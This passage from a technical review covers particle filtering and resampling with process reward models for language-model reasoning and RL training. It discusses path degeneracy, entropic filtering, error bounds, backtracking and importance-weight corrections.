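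Puri and colleagues' results support particle filtering as a way of finding one good answer. They compared it with DVTS, a version of beam search that runs several independent searches to preserve variety. With 64 solutions per problem, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solved 74.4% of the MATH-500 problems with particle filtering and 65.7% with DVTS. Particle filtering's advantage was 6.8 percentage points with the smaller Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and 1.6 points with a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics. Puri and colleagues didn't report how many early prefixes survived, so the higher accuracy doesn't show that random draws prevented early pruning.

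The exponential rule also selects more gently than proportional weights. In the example with one mock program, proportional weights would raise the expected share of mock programs in a very large set from one in eight to 92% after two rounds, while exponential weights would take five rounds to reach 89%. Random draws with moderate weights keep the other prefixes in the set longer, but mock programs still come to dominate it if they keep their high scores.

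### Evidence that particle filters still collapse

Giannone and colleagues (ICML 2026) present three kinds of evidence that particle filters often settle on a few prefixes too early.

Given the first 1,000 tokens of solutions to 128 MATH-500 problems, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B overestimated how often continuations would succeed. A weaker process reward model based on Llama overestimated this by more.

The weights also became uneven early. On competition problems from AIME 2024 and 2025, the variance of the weights in an ordinary particle filter rose rapidly during the first 50 steps, whether the filter used 4, 8, 16 or 32 particles.

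Accuracy was higher where the effective sample size (ESS) was higher, too. This is weaker evidence that low diversity causes failure, because problem difficulty could affect both. On an easy problem, most prefixes are good and get similar scores, so both the ESS and the success rate are high even if resampling makes no difference. The comparison also pools runs with different numbers of particles.

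These findings conflict less with those of Puri and colleagues than they seem to. Giannone and colleagues' pseudocode takes the logarithm of each score before applying an exponential, so the weights are proportional to the scores. Under the exponential rule as Puri and colleagues write it, the ESS could not drop below 79% of N in a single round. The severe collapse therefore depends partly on the weighting rule, while the gradual loss of ancestry occurs under both rules.

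### Flattening the weights when the ESS is low

The remedy that Giannone and colleagues propose, entropic particle filtering, weakens selection when a few particles have most of the weight. It divides the logarithms of the scores by a temperature. A temperature above 1 brings the weights closer together, and one below 1 pushes them further apart. The main formula for the temperature at step t of T is

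$$\frac{1}{\beta_t} = \frac{N}{\mathrm{ESS}(t)}\left(1-\frac{t}{T}\right)$$

and the weight of particle i, with score s_i, is proportional to s_i raised to the power β_t.

This formula omits a lower limit on the temperature. As written, the temperature falls to 0 at the end of a run, which would give nearly every copy to the top scorer, although the text describes β_t as moving towards 1. The pseudocode keeps the temperature at 1 or above. It also leaves the weights unchanged unless the ESS is below a threshold. The experiments set this threshold at half of N and use the method only during the first half of the steps.

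The logarithm also matters. The main text puts the PRM's score directly into the exponential, as Puri and colleagues do. With scores between 0 and 1, the ESS would then never fall below the threshold, so the method would never resample.

In the example with one particle at 0.9 and seven at 0.1, the ESS is 2.9, which is below the threshold of 4. One tenth of the way through the run, the temperature is 2.5, which lowers the average number of copies of the 0.9 particle from 4.5 to 2.1 and raises the ESS to 6.9.

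If the favourite is the mock program and the others have true values of 0.5, flattening raises the expected number of successes among eight continuations from 2.2 to 3.2. If all the scores are correct, it lowers that number from 4.4 to 2.5. The method reduces the effect of all large differences in score, because a mistaken score can lower the ESS in the same way as a real difference in quality.

### Systematic resampling removes avoidable losses

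The pseudocode for entropic filtering also replaces multinomial resampling with *systematic resampling*. The system lines up the particles on a scale from 0 to 1, giving each a segment as long as its weight. It then draws one random number u between 0 and 1 and places N evenly spaced pointers at

$$\frac{i-1+u}{N}, \qquad i = 1,\dots,N$$

Each particle gets one copy for every pointer that lands in its segment. A particle with an expected 4.5 copies gets either four or five, and one with an expected 0.5 gets either none or one. Any particle with a weight of at least 1/N always survives.

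When all weights are equal, systematic resampling gives every particle exactly one copy, which Jacob and colleagues point out removes path degeneracy completely. When weights are unequal, it gives each particle the same average number of copies as independent draws would, so an overrated prefix still gets too many. In simulations by Koskela and colleagues, the time to a common ancestor still grew in proportion to N under systematic resampling and two other widely used alternatives to independent draws.

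The table shows the effect of each change in the example.

| Weights and draw | Favourite's average copies | Chance that any given other particle vanishes |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional, multinomial | 4.5 | 60% |
| Proportional, systematic | 4.5 | 50% |
| Flattened, multinomial | 2.1 | 41% |
| Flattened, systematic | 2.1 | 15% |

The pseudocode for the ordinary filter uses multinomial resampling. If the experiments followed the pseudocode, some of the improvement from entropic filtering may come from drawing samples more evenly than multinomial resampling does.

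### What lookahead adds

Giannone and colleagues also try to make the scores more informative by looking one step ahead. Before resampling, the policy writes one extra step for each particle and the PRM scores the result. The system multiplies the particle's weight by this new score, discards the extra step and resamples. This lowers the weight of a prefix that looks good but leads to a bad next step.

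The same PRM supplies both scores, so a shared error can count twice. Suppose a mock program scores 0.9 and a correct subtraction 0.5, and both keep their scores after one more step. The program is 1.8 times as likely as the subtraction to fill a given place without lookahead, and 3.2 times as likely with it. Lookahead helps only if the next step exposes the mistake in a way the PRM recognises.

### Results with entropic filtering

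The main tests used 128 randomly chosen problems from each of four benchmarks. The table shows the percentage of correct final answers.

| Model | Method | GSM8K | MATH-500 | DeepMath | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Ordinary filter | 93.8 | 60.2 | 22.7 | 8.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Entropic filter | 93.8 | 66.4 | 25.0 | 10.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary filter | 96.2 | 70.3 | 34.4 | 10.2 |
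| Qwen2.5-7B | Entropic filter | 95.8 | 71.1 | 35.9 | 10.9 |

The smaller model's gain on MATH-500 is eight problems, and it reappeared when Giannone and colleagues averaged three runs. The larger model's gains on the three harder sets are only one or two problems each. With 128 problems, a result near 60% has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, although comparing two methods on the same problems reduces the uncertainty somewhat.

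Results on the AIME problems were mixed. Each year's set contains only 30 problems, and the figures below are averages over five runs and over budgets of 2 to 32 particles.

| Model | Problem set | Ordinary filter | Entropic filter | Entropic filter with lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | AIME 2024 | 9.0% | 11.2% | Not reported |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | AIME 2025 | 4.5% | 7.3% | Not reported |
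| Qwen2.5-7B | AIME 2024 | 21.6% | 21.0% | Not reported |
| Qwen2.5-7B | AIME 2025 | 19.8% | 25.1% | Not reported |
| Qwen3-0.6B | AIME 2024 | 12.2% | 11.4% | 13.5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | AIME 2025 | 16.4% | 18.4% | 19.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | AIME 2024 | 20.4% | 25.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | AIME 2025 | 18.6% | 20.8% | 23.0% |

The paper concludes that entropic filtering helps most with few particles, but some of its results show the opposite. With entropic filtering, the 1.5-billion-parameter model solved about 3% of AIME 2024 problems using two or four particles, compared with 6% with the ordinary filter. Using 16 particles, it solved 20%, compared with 10% with the ordinary filter.

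The entropic filter outperformed the ordinary filter only when longer solutions were allowed. On AIME 2025 with Qwen3-1.7B, the ordinary filter scored 20.0% and the entropic filter 18.9% with a limit of 4,000 tokens per solution. With a limit of 12,000 tokens, the ordinary filter scored 26.6% and the entropic filter 38.9%. Best-of-N, which never resamples, scored 28.8%, slightly more than the ordinary filter. The ordinary filter gained little from the higher limit and also produced shorter solutions, which is consistent with early collapse.

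The solutions from entropic filtering also differed more from each other in vocabulary and meaning, as measured by three text-embedding models. This supports the claim that the method preserves variety, but solutions can differ in wording without differing in approach. With 32 particles, entropic filtering also took 37% longer than ordinary filtering on the average AIME 2024 problem, or 53% longer with lookahead.

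Giannone and colleagues acknowledge that their method can reduce the effect of overconfidence but can't correct scores that are consistently wrong.

### Resampling less often

A common fix in statistics is to resample only when the effective sample size (ESS) falls below a threshold such as N/2. Resampling then happens less often, so a prefix has fewer chances to disappear. In the opening arithmetic example, with two mock programs among eight prefixes, the ESS is 6.3, which is above the threshold of 4, so the system would continue all eight.

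Koskela and colleagues explain that without any resampling there is no path degeneracy, but the weights usually become so uneven that the variance of the filter's estimates grows exponentially with the length of the run. The filter then spends most of its computation on particles with almost no weight. Resampling less often reduces path degeneracy but lets the weights become more uneven. The system also has to carry the weights forward between resampling rounds, because otherwise the scores from steps without resampling would have no effect.

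Resampling only when the effective sample size (ESS) falls below a threshold responds to a low ESS in the opposite way to entropic filtering. The standard filter resamples when the weights are uneven because, in the usual statistical setting, they come from a known model of the evidence. Entropic filtering instead weakens selection when the weights are uneven, because a process reward model's (PRM's) strong preference may be a mistake. If the PRM overrates a language model's prefix, an ESS threshold can delay copying until the PRM favours that prefix most.

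### Changing the copies after resampling

Another repair, called rejuvenation, makes the copies different again. After resampling, the system proposes a change to each copy and accepts or rejects it with the Metropolis–Hastings rule, a standard method for sampling from a chosen distribution. Suppose the target distribution is the policy's probability of a prefix multiplied by its score. If the system deletes the last few steps of a prefix x and has the policy write replacements, giving x′, the policy's probabilities cancel and the chance of accepting the change is

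$$\min\left(1,\frac{s(x')}{s(x)}\right)$$

These moves can restore variety in the recent steps, but they still favor steps that the PRM scores higher. With the scores from the arithmetic example, the system would accept a change from a mock program to a correct subtraction 56% of the time (0.5/0.9), and would always accept the reverse change. A move that rewrites only the last few steps can't bring back an opening that has disappeared. Rewriting the prefix from its first step can, but the policy must then regenerate all of it.

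Puri and colleagues tried a related method called particle Gibbs, which runs the filter several times and carries one solution from each run into the next. Resampling can copy that solution but can't remove it. With the same total budget, particle Gibbs was not clearly better than a single run with more particles.

On 100 MATH-500 problems, splitting the particles into independent groups of 16 generally made better use of extra computation than running one large filter. Particles in different groups can't replace one another, so at least one opening survives in each group. TSR's narrow beam search gives the same protection during training because its searches are separate. PATR has too few rounds of selection to lose many openings.

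### Path degeneracy in planners for RL

Path degeneracy has a more direct effect when an RL system uses a particle filter to plan. The planner simulates many sequences of actions from the current state, resamples them according to their expected rewards, and uses the survivors to choose its first action. In SPO (Sequential Monte Carlo Policy Optimisation), one of the planners that Giannone and colleagues review, the resulting sequences also serve as training targets for the policy.

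Repeated resampling over a long planning horizon can remove all but one of the first actions, even if several are equally good. Suppose four of eight particles begin with one action and four with another, and all scores stay equal. After eight rounds of multinomial resampling, one of the actions has disappeared in 55% of runs. The planner then recommends the other with apparent certainty, although the scores never favored it. Across many runs, each action survives equally often, unless the scores consistently overrate one of them.

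*Trust-Region Twisted Policy Improvement* (2025) aims to reduce path degeneracy in such planners by adding trust-region constraints, which limit how far updates can shift the particles' distribution. Another approach in the review uses a critic, a learned estimate of future reward, to guide resampling towards promising sequences while preserving variety. Both were developed for RL planning in general. Giannone and colleagues expect them to be difficult to apply to long reasoning by language models, where an accurate value estimate is hard to learn and the candidates may lose their variety before the planner reaches its horizon.

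## How score errors build up over many steps

A filter that resamples 20 times uses 20 rounds of scores, and the PRM can be wrong in every round. How much these errors accumulate depends on how many particles the filter keeps and whether the weighting rule counts the same score more than once.

### Product and ratio weighting

Suppose all prefixes in a very large set have the same true value, but the PRM overrates half of them by 20%. Under *product weighting*, the system resamples in proportion to the full score at every checkpoint, so the number of overrated prefixes relative to the others grows by a factor of 1.2 each time. After five checkpoints, the total factor is 1.2⁵, or about 2.5, and the overrated prefixes' share of the set has grown from 50% to 71%. After 20 checkpoints, it is 97%.

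Golowich and colleagues use *ratio weighting*, which divides each new score by the previous one. If s₁ to s₅ are the scores of a growing prefix at five checkpoints, and s₀ is the score of the task before the policy has written anything, the ratios multiply to

$$\frac{s_1}{s_0}\cdot\frac{s_2}{s_1}\cdot\frac{s_3}{s_2}\cdot\frac{s_4}{s_3}\cdot\frac{s_5}{s_4}=\frac{s_5}{s_0}$$

The scores in between cancel, so the overrated prefixes gain 20% at the first checkpoint and nothing afterwards, and their share stays at 55%. If the verifier's reward replaces the last score, the last ratio also removes that 20%.

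Product weighting distorts the set of prefixes even when every score is right. If one prefix has a true value of 0.8 at every checkpoint and another has 0.4, the first should get twice as many copies, but after five checkpoints product weighting gives it 32 times as many. The ordinary filters tested by Puri and colleagues and by Giannone and colleagues have this problem because they apply the full score in every round.

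Independent errors also accumulate more slowly under ratio weighting. If the logarithm of each score has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, the logarithm of the total weight after five rounds has noise with a standard deviation of about 0.45 under product weighting. Under ratio weighting it stays at 0.2, because the product of the ratios contains only the noise in the latest score. However, each ratio contains noise from two scores, so any single round of resampling is somewhat more random.

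TRAILMIX, an image generator described in *Diffusion Steering via Adaptive Reward Estimation and Resampling* (Gourabathina, Tonekaboni and colleagues, 2026), uses the same idea. It develops several images in parallel and resamples them as they take shape, subtracting the score that earlier rounds have applied before each new round. With four images it scored 56.3 on GenEval, a test of how well images match their prompts, compared with 53.0 for an older particle method. With two images it did worse than the older method. TRAILMIX also previews the finished images and adjusts the selection pressure, so the weighting rule may explain only part of the gain with four images.

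In RL, the last correction weights finished rollouts by a reward of 0 or 1, which removes every failure. The remaining rollouts all have the same reward, so their advantages are zero. A training system therefore has reason to skip this correction, but the group then keeps its 20% excess of overrated rollouts.

### Why early errors still matter in a small set

A later score can correct an earlier one only if a copy of the prefix has survived. In the opening arithmetic example, the prefix that adds first has a true value of 0.9 but a score of 0.3, and it disappears from 54% of groups in the first draw. When it survives, ratio weighting makes up for the low score. When the reward is the last score, a success that began by adding gets a weight of 1/0.3, while a successful mock program gets only 1/0.9.

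With a very large set of particles, these weights exactly restore the policy's own mix of right answers, 24% of which begin by adding. With eight particles, the average share is 21%, and more than half of the groups contain no right answer that begins by adding.

The average is too low because every run counts equally. A run that loses its best prefixes by chance ends with a low total weight and should count for less. But the filter rescales the weights within each run to add up to one, which erases the difference in total weight between runs. In this example, a single resampling causes a small bias, and every further checkpoint can add to it.

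In the extreme case, the system follows a single prefix and picks each next step with probability proportional to the policy's probability times the score. Rohatgi and colleagues construct an example in which a policy writes the letters "a", "b" and "c" at random, and a text is correct if it contains no "c". The PRM is exact except that it overrates any prefix ending in "a". If it overrates these prefixes by 20%, the system writes "a" 54.5% of the time instead of 50%.

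The standard measure of this damage is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Here it is about 0.16 for texts of 20 letters and 0.69 for texts of 500, growing roughly with the square root of the length.

In a very large set of prefixes with ratio weighting, the same PRM would distort only the last letter. A prefix ending in "a" would gain 20% at one checkpoint and lose that gain at the next, because its new score would be low compared with its old one. A single prefix has nothing to be compared with, so the loss never takes effect. A group of eight falls between these two cases.

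### A bound on the sampling error

Golowich and colleagues ask how many particles a filter needs to sample accurately. Their target is the policy's own distribution reweighted by the reward:

$$\pi^*(x) \propto \pi(x)\,r(x)$$

When rewards are 0 or 1, this consists of only the policy's right answers, in their original proportions. The analysis depends on two conditions.

- *Coverage*: no single step multiplies the true value of a prefix by more than C. If success depends on one very unlikely step, C is large, and a small set will probably miss that step.
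- *Accuracy*: the scores are close to the true values on average. For each step h, the paper measures the gap with the chi-square divergence

$$D_h = \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\!\left[\frac{s}{V^*}\right]\cdot\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\!\left[\frac{V^*}{s}\right]-1$$

Both averages are taken over the prefixes of right answers. If every score is too high by the same factor, the factor cancels and D_h is 0. In the arithmetic example, C is 1.95 and D_h is 0.95.

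With ratio weighting, N particles and H steps, the total variation distance between the filter's output and the target is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{C}{N}}\left(H+\sum_{h=1}^{H-1}\sqrt{D_h}\right)$$

For a 20-step solution with C = 2 and D_h = 1 throughout, close to the values in the arithmetic example, the bracket is 39. The bound then guarantees accuracy with the following numbers of particles.

| Largest allowed distance | Perfect PRM | PRM with D_h = 1 |
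|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3,200 | 12,168 |
| 0.1 | 80,000 | 304,200 |

RL groups often contain about eight rollouts. With eight particles the bound is 19.5, which guarantees nothing because the distance can't exceed 1. Eight particles may still be enough, since the theorem gives a number of particles that always suffices, and a particular task may need far fewer.

A few right answers that the PRM scores near zero can make the chi-square divergence enormous. A second version of the theorem counts those answers separately. At each step where the PRM scores them near zero, it adds their share of the target to the error bound, and using more particles doesn't reduce this part. For example, an approach that accounts for 2% of right answers and scores near zero at one step adds 2 percentage points to the bound.

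### What small sets cannot do

Golowich and colleagues also prove that, even with a perfect PRM, an ordinary particle filter can need a number of particles that grows with the square root of the number of steps. In their example, the policy writes 0 or 1 with equal probability, and every 1 doubles the true value, so the target contains a 1 in 66.7% of the positions. Their formula gives 64.7% for a filter with eight particles.

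That shortfall recurs at every step, so the distance from the target grows from about 0.07 after 20 steps to 0.48 after 1,000. So eight particles do well on short solutions in this example, even though the general bound gives no guarantee. These distances are for one particle picked at random from each run, and they don't show how similar the eight particles in a run are to one another.

Another theorem covers every filter that chooses its survivors without using later scores. It allows the PRM to be wrong by a constant factor, up to about 20. For any fixed number of particles, some tasks are then long enough that the filter almost never produces certain outcomes that together have a probability of at least one half in the target. The proof uses a PRM whose scores reflect each choice only after the filter has committed to it. The filter can either guess or divide its particles between the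 options, which leaves fewer for later choices.

The required number of particles grows extremely slowly with length, though. The construction for N particles has N^(4N) steps, which is 256 for two particles and roughly 8 × 10²⁸ for eight. The construction shows that a filter that doesn't look ahead can't remove the effect of length, but it doesn't directly apply to groups of eight at realistic lengths.

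### Errors from one step to the next

The true value of a prefix equals the average true value of its possible next steps, weighted by the policy's probabilities. A PRM's scores can follow this rule from step to step and still be wrong about a prefix's value. The *Bellman error* measures how far the scores depart from the rule. *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (Zhu and Lu, 2026) bases its analysis on this step-to-step consistency.

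Zhu and Lu prove that a particle filter's computation grows polynomially with the number of steps T in a solution if the Bellman error is at most on the order of 1/T. With larger errors, it must grow exponentially on some tasks. The dividing line is 1/T because errors compound. Over 20 steps, an error of 5% in the same direction at each step compounds to a factor of 2.7, while 20% compounds to a factor of 38. Over 100 steps, 1% at each step still gives 2.7, but 20% gives about 80 million.

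Zhu and Lu's condition limits the PRM's Bellman error at each step, whereas Golowich and colleagues limit how far its scores are from the true values and tolerate a constant factor. Bellman errors of 1/T can compound to a factor of at most about 2.7 over a whole solution, so a PRM that meets Zhu and Lu's condition is also within a constant factor of the true values. Rohatgi and colleagues find something similar for a system that follows a single prefix. If the scores obey the averaging rule exactly, an error in them doesn't grow with length.

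A mock program that scores 0.9 until the end obeys the rule at every step except the last, where the average reward is only 0.1. That one error is a factor of nine, so Zhu and Lu's guarantee doesn't cover it. Their bound on the filter's computation grows with the sixth power of the largest factor by which a score can change in one step. A factor of two multiplies the bound by 64, and a factor of nine multiplies it by more than 500,000.

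### What happened in language models

Golowich and colleagues first tested their theory on a task where they could calculate the true values. The target was the text that a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, writes when asked for a short story. They built 50 artificial PRMs whose errors were large for the first tokens and shrank to zero by the last of 64. With 32 particles and ratio weighting, PRMs with larger errors tended to produce higher sampling error (correlation 0.81). Early errors therefore affected the finished texts even though the scores were exact by the end.

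The results were different on mathematics problems. Golowich and colleagues ran a particle filter 100 times on each MATH-500 problem, using a small Qwen2.5 model, 32 particles and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B as the scorer, and took the highest-scoring finished solution as the answer. On the vast majority of problems, the particle filter was at least as accurate as best-of-N with 32 independent solutions. The results on AIME 2024 and 2025 were similar. This problem-by-problem comparison is stronger evidence than a higher average, which is possible even with heavy losses on some problems.

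Golowich and colleagues then made the PRM's scores sharper or flatter on ten of the problems and measured both the chi-square divergence and the accuracy of a randomly chosen particle. A larger divergence often went with higher accuracy, the opposite of what the theory would suggest. They suspect that sharper scores remove more of the wrong partial solutions but also some kinds of right ones, and that losing the right ones makes the divergence rise sharply even while accuracy improves. Ten problems are a small sample, and the experiment changed only the sharpness of one PRM's scores, so it doesn't show that other kinds of score error are harmless.

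The filter's advantage over best-of-N may also depend on the policy. *Beyond the Frontier* (Tran, Le and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on four sets of mathematics problems, again with 32 particles or solutions and the same PRM. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the filter averaged 51.9% and best-of-N 52.6%. With the smaller Phi-4-mini-Instruct, the filter averaged 46.1% and best-of-N 45.2%. The filter generated more text than best-of-N with both models. A PRM probably helps more when the policy is weak, as it was in Golowich and colleagues' experiments.

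### One right answer or the right mix

These results conflict less than they appear to, because accurate sampling and finding a right answer are different goals. Suppose 90% of a policy's right answers use algebra and 10% use a diagram. A filter that produces only correct algebra solutions is always right, but it never produces the diagram solutions, so its total variation distance from the target is 0.1 and its chi-square divergence is infinite.

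In *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation*, Botta, Li and colleagues (2025) point out that producing one valid text is easier than sampling valid texts with the right probabilities. In their example, a policy writes zeros and ones at random, and any string with at least one 0 is valid. A perfect checker rejects a prefix only when no valid continuation exists. For three-digit strings, it intervenes only after the policy has written 11, when it forces the last digit to be 0. All outputs are valid, but 110 appears a quarter of the time and each of the other six valid strings an eighth of the time. In the target distribution, each of the seven valid strings has a probability of one seventh.

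The wrong mix of approaches matters in RL because an approach missing from the rollouts gets no reinforcement in that round. It does no harm when someone wants only one proof or one working program.

### Rejection sampling

Part of the filter's error comes from rescaling the weights within each set, and rejection sampling can remove it. Golowich and colleagues propose a filter that picks a surviving prefix at random, lets the policy add a step, and accepts the result with probability

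$$\frac{s_{\text{new}}}{\eta\,s_{\text{old}}}$$

It repeats this until it has N accepted prefixes. η must be large enough to keep the acceptance probability at or below 1. Each accepted prefix takes about η attempts if the scores are consistent from step to step. Whether the filter accepts a prefix no longer depends on the other particles, and with a perfect PRM a single particle samples exactly.

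The new error bound is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt N}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sqrt{D_h}$$

For 20 steps with D_h = 1, keeping the distance below 0.1 now takes 40,000 particles instead of 304,200. If D_h is 0.0025, 100 particles are enough. The method thus helps most when the PRM is already good. It doesn't correct the scores, so a mock program scored at 0.9 still gets too many places. Golowich and colleagues support the method with proofs, but their experiments use the ordinary filter.

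The system can also reject whole runs. It multiplies the average weights from every step of a run, accepts the run with a probability proportional to the result, and otherwise starts again. Runs that lost their best prefixes tend to have low averages, so the system rejects them more often. The remaining error then shrinks exponentially as the number of particles grows. This requires every score to be within some factor of the true value. The number of particles needed grows with the fourth power of that factor, which is 16 for a factor of two and 6,561 for the factor of nine by which the PRM overrates the mock programs.

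### Backtracking

Rohatgi and colleagues let the system delete steps. Their algorithm, VGB (value-guided sampling with stochastic backtracking), follows one prefix at a time. At each move it can add a step, with a probability proportional to the policy's probability times the new score, or delete the last step, with a probability proportional to the current score. (It also pauses half the time, for mathematical reasons.) If the current score is s and the average score of the possible next steps is m, the chance that a move goes backwards is

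$$\frac{s}{s+m}$$

When a prefix's score equals the average score of its next steps, the chance of backtracking is 50%. If a mock program scores 0.9 but its next steps average 0.1, the chance rises to 90%. If a prefix scores 0.3 and its next steps average 0.9, the chance falls to 25%. Backtracking therefore uses later scores to correct earlier ones without needing a large set for comparison.

The walk can even undo a shared error that lasts until the end. Suppose the program keeps its score of 0.9 throughout and then succeeds one time in ten. At the final step the reward replaces the score, and the walk turns back 90% of the time. This depends on a sound verifier. If the verifier accepts any output that contains the word "python", as in the experiment by Egashira and colleagues, a wrong output that contains the word will not make the walk turn back.

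VGB gets as close to the target as desired if the final rewards are exact and the scores are wrong by at most a constant factor. The number of moves it needs grows with the square of the solution's length and the fourth power of the error factor. VGB must make these moves one after another, while a particle filter can extend all its prefixes at once, so the filter's running time grows only in proportion to length. Despite this difference, Golowich and colleagues prove that a certain kind of particle filter visits the same collection of prefixes as VGB, with the same probabilities.

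VGB improved some measures but not others. On the task with the letters a, b and c, with a PRM trained from samples, VGB stayed closer to the target than the method without backtracking, and the gap widened with length. Rohatgi and colleagues also had Qwen-2.5-0.5B write test cases for a Python function. When they compared the lengths of the test cases with those in the target, VGB's error was 69.8 (standard error 8.0), against 92.2 (standard error 6.6) without backtracking. The two methods produced similar types of test case and about the same share of distinct ones, 37%. On a task that required avoiding the letter "e", a model judge rated VGB's sentences more coherent. Most of these gains required extra computation.

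### Keeping old prefixes

Tran and colleagues keep old prefixes in a pool so that the system can return to those it didn't draw. The pool grows by N prefixes per round, so with eight particles it holds about 160 after 20 rounds. The system stores the prefixes as text and recomputes the model's internal state only when it returns to one.

Keeping earlier prefixes in a pool doesn't alone help a search that always extends the top scorers. Suppose the search extends the best eight prefixes and leaves them in the pool. Each scores at least as high as any prefix the search passed over, so the next best eight must come from these same prefixes and their new extensions. The search never reaches the prefixes it passed over.

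*Subpool selection* solves this by drawing part of the pool at random and extending the top scorers within that part. The fraction it draws equals the pool's average score, so when scores are low, the draw is smaller and the selection more random. With 160 prefixes and an average score of 0.5, it draws 80. If it extends the best eight of those, the prefix that ranks 20th overall has about a 9% chance of selection in each round, compared with zero without the random draw.

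The other method adds the pool to a particle filter. It resamples from old and new prefixes together and adjusts the weights to account for the mixing. A "powered" version also raises the scores to a power, which can increase selection pressure. Tran and colleagues tested these changes with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The table shows averages over four sets of math problems.

| Method | Particles | Old prefixes available | Accuracy | Tokens per problem |
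|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle filter | 16 | No | 49.1% | 13,634 |
| Particle filter with pool | 8 | Yes | 52.3% | 17,641 |
| Powered filter | 16 | No | 51.1% | 17,358 |
| Powered filter with pool | 8 | Yes | 53.8% | 17,266 |
| Top scorers from whole pool | 8 | Stored but out of reach | 51.6% | 18,497 |
| Subpool selection | 8 | Yes | 54.7% | 16,314 |

The fairest comparison is between the powered filters with and without a pool, which used almost the same number of tokens, whereas the plain filter with a pool generated 29% more text than the one without. The pool raised the powered filter's average by 2.7 points. But the averages give the 30 problems of AIME 2024 as much weight as the 500 of MATH-500, where the pool raised the powered filter's accuracy by only 1.5 points, from 86.0% to 87.5%.

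The pool gives an underrated prefix more chances, but it doesn't change the prefix's score. It can recover a good prefix that was lost through bad luck or through an error that favoured its competitors only briefly. Tran and colleagues prove that as the number of particles grows, the powered filter with a pool approaches a distribution defined by the policy's probabilities and the PRM's scores, not by the true values. A mock program that always scores 0.9 would therefore keep its excess share of the pool however many particles the filter had.

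## How the policy update carries score errors into the model

When resampling is used only to produce an answer, the errors in a set of prefixes are discarded with the set. In training, the policy update makes the surviving rollouts more likely, and the next round samples from the updated policy. A score error can therefore grow from one round to the next. Whether it does depends on the source of the reward and on what happens to the rollouts that selection removes.

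### The gradient of a resampled group

Ordinary RL tries to raise the policy's average reward. If π(x) is the probability that the policy writes rollout x, and r(x) is the reward, the update follows the gradient

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}\big[(r(x)-b)\,\nabla\log\pi(x)\big]$$

Here ∇ log π(x) is the change in the model's parameters that makes x more likely, and b is the average reward used for comparison. The formula assumes that the rollouts come from π. In a large resampled group they come from a different distribution:

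$$q(x) = \frac{w(x)\,\pi(x)}{Z}, \qquad Z=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[w(x)]$$

The *selection factor* w(x) is the relative number of copies that a rollout of this kind receives. In the opening arithmetic example it was 1.8 for the mock programs and 0.6 for the prefix that adds first. An update that ignores the change follows

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\big[(r(x)-b)\,\nabla\log\pi(x)\big] = \frac{1}{Z}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}\big[w(x)\,(r(x)-b)\,\nabla\log\pi(x)\big]$$

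This is the gradient for a different reward, w(x)(r(x) − b), so the PRM's scores affect what the policy learns even if they aren't part of r(x).

Suppose that, on one type of problem, a policy uses a right method that the PRM recognises in 20% of its attempts, a right method that the PRM underrates in another 20%, and a wrong method that the PRM overrates in the remaining 60%. Their selection factors are 1, 0.5 and 1.5, so after resampling they make up 16.7%, 8.3% and 75% of the group. With a sound verifier, b is 0.25, and the update treats the three methods as if their rewards were 0.75, 0.375 and −0.375. The update still discourages the wrong method, but it gives the underrated method only half as much credit as the recognised one.

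The clipped ratio in GRPO doesn't correct this, because it compares the new and old probabilities of each token given the text before it. Copying a prefix changes how often that text appears in the group but not its token probabilities, so the ratio still starts at 1. In PATR, the shared steps before a branching point enter the update once for each child. Li and colleagues argue that the bias from branching is limited because the current policy still generates every action, but that holds only for the steps after the branching point.

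### Importance weights and their cost

The standard correction multiplies each rollout's contribution by an *importance weight*:

$$\frac{\pi(x)}{q(x)} = \frac{Z}{w(x)}$$

In the example, weights of 1.2, 2.4 and 0.8 restore the original proportions of 20%, 20% and 60%. The group's average reward must also use these weights, or the update would compare rollouts with 0.25 instead of the policy's true average of 0.4.

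These weights are easy to get in a particle filter, which has already calculated the probability of each copy. In a tree like PATR's, a rollout's weight would halve at every split into two children. If selection always drops a certain kind of prefix, as beam search can do with low scorers, weights can't help because no rollouts with that kind of prefix remain.

The correction also makes the gradient noisier. With N weighted rollouts, the effective sample size is roughly

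$$\frac{N}{\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\big[(\pi(x)/q(x))^2\big]}$$

The denominator in the example is 1.2, so eight rollouts count as 6.7. If the same selection factors applied at each of five checkpoints, the denominator would be about 32. The underrated method would then supply only 0.13% of the rollouts, and each of those rollouts would have a weight of 152. *Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy* (2026) describes the same problem at the token level, where a few tokens with very large ratios can dominate the gradient. Correcting each token only by its own ratio, as PPO does, leaves some bias.

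Experiments with hints show that the correction can matter. In *Off-Context GRPO*, Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues (2026) gave the policy part of a solution to each hard problem as a hint, then weighted the update to train the policy to solve the problem without the hint. If p₀ is the success rate without the hint and p₁ the rate with it, the weights multiply the contribution of successes by an average of p₀/p₁ and that of failures by (1 − p₀)/(1 − p₁). On hard problems from the MATH dataset, showing the full solution prefix raised the success rate from 9.1% to 79.0%. At those rates, successes count for an average of 0.12 times their usual amount and failures for 4.3 times.

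The corrected method beat ordinary GRPO by an average of 3.9 points on maths benchmarks. Hint-based methods without the correction did worse than ordinary GRPO on models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. *Adaptive Guidance Accelerates Reinforcement Learning of Reasoning Models* (2025) likewise found training most stable when the weights accounted for the hint and the usual clipping was off.

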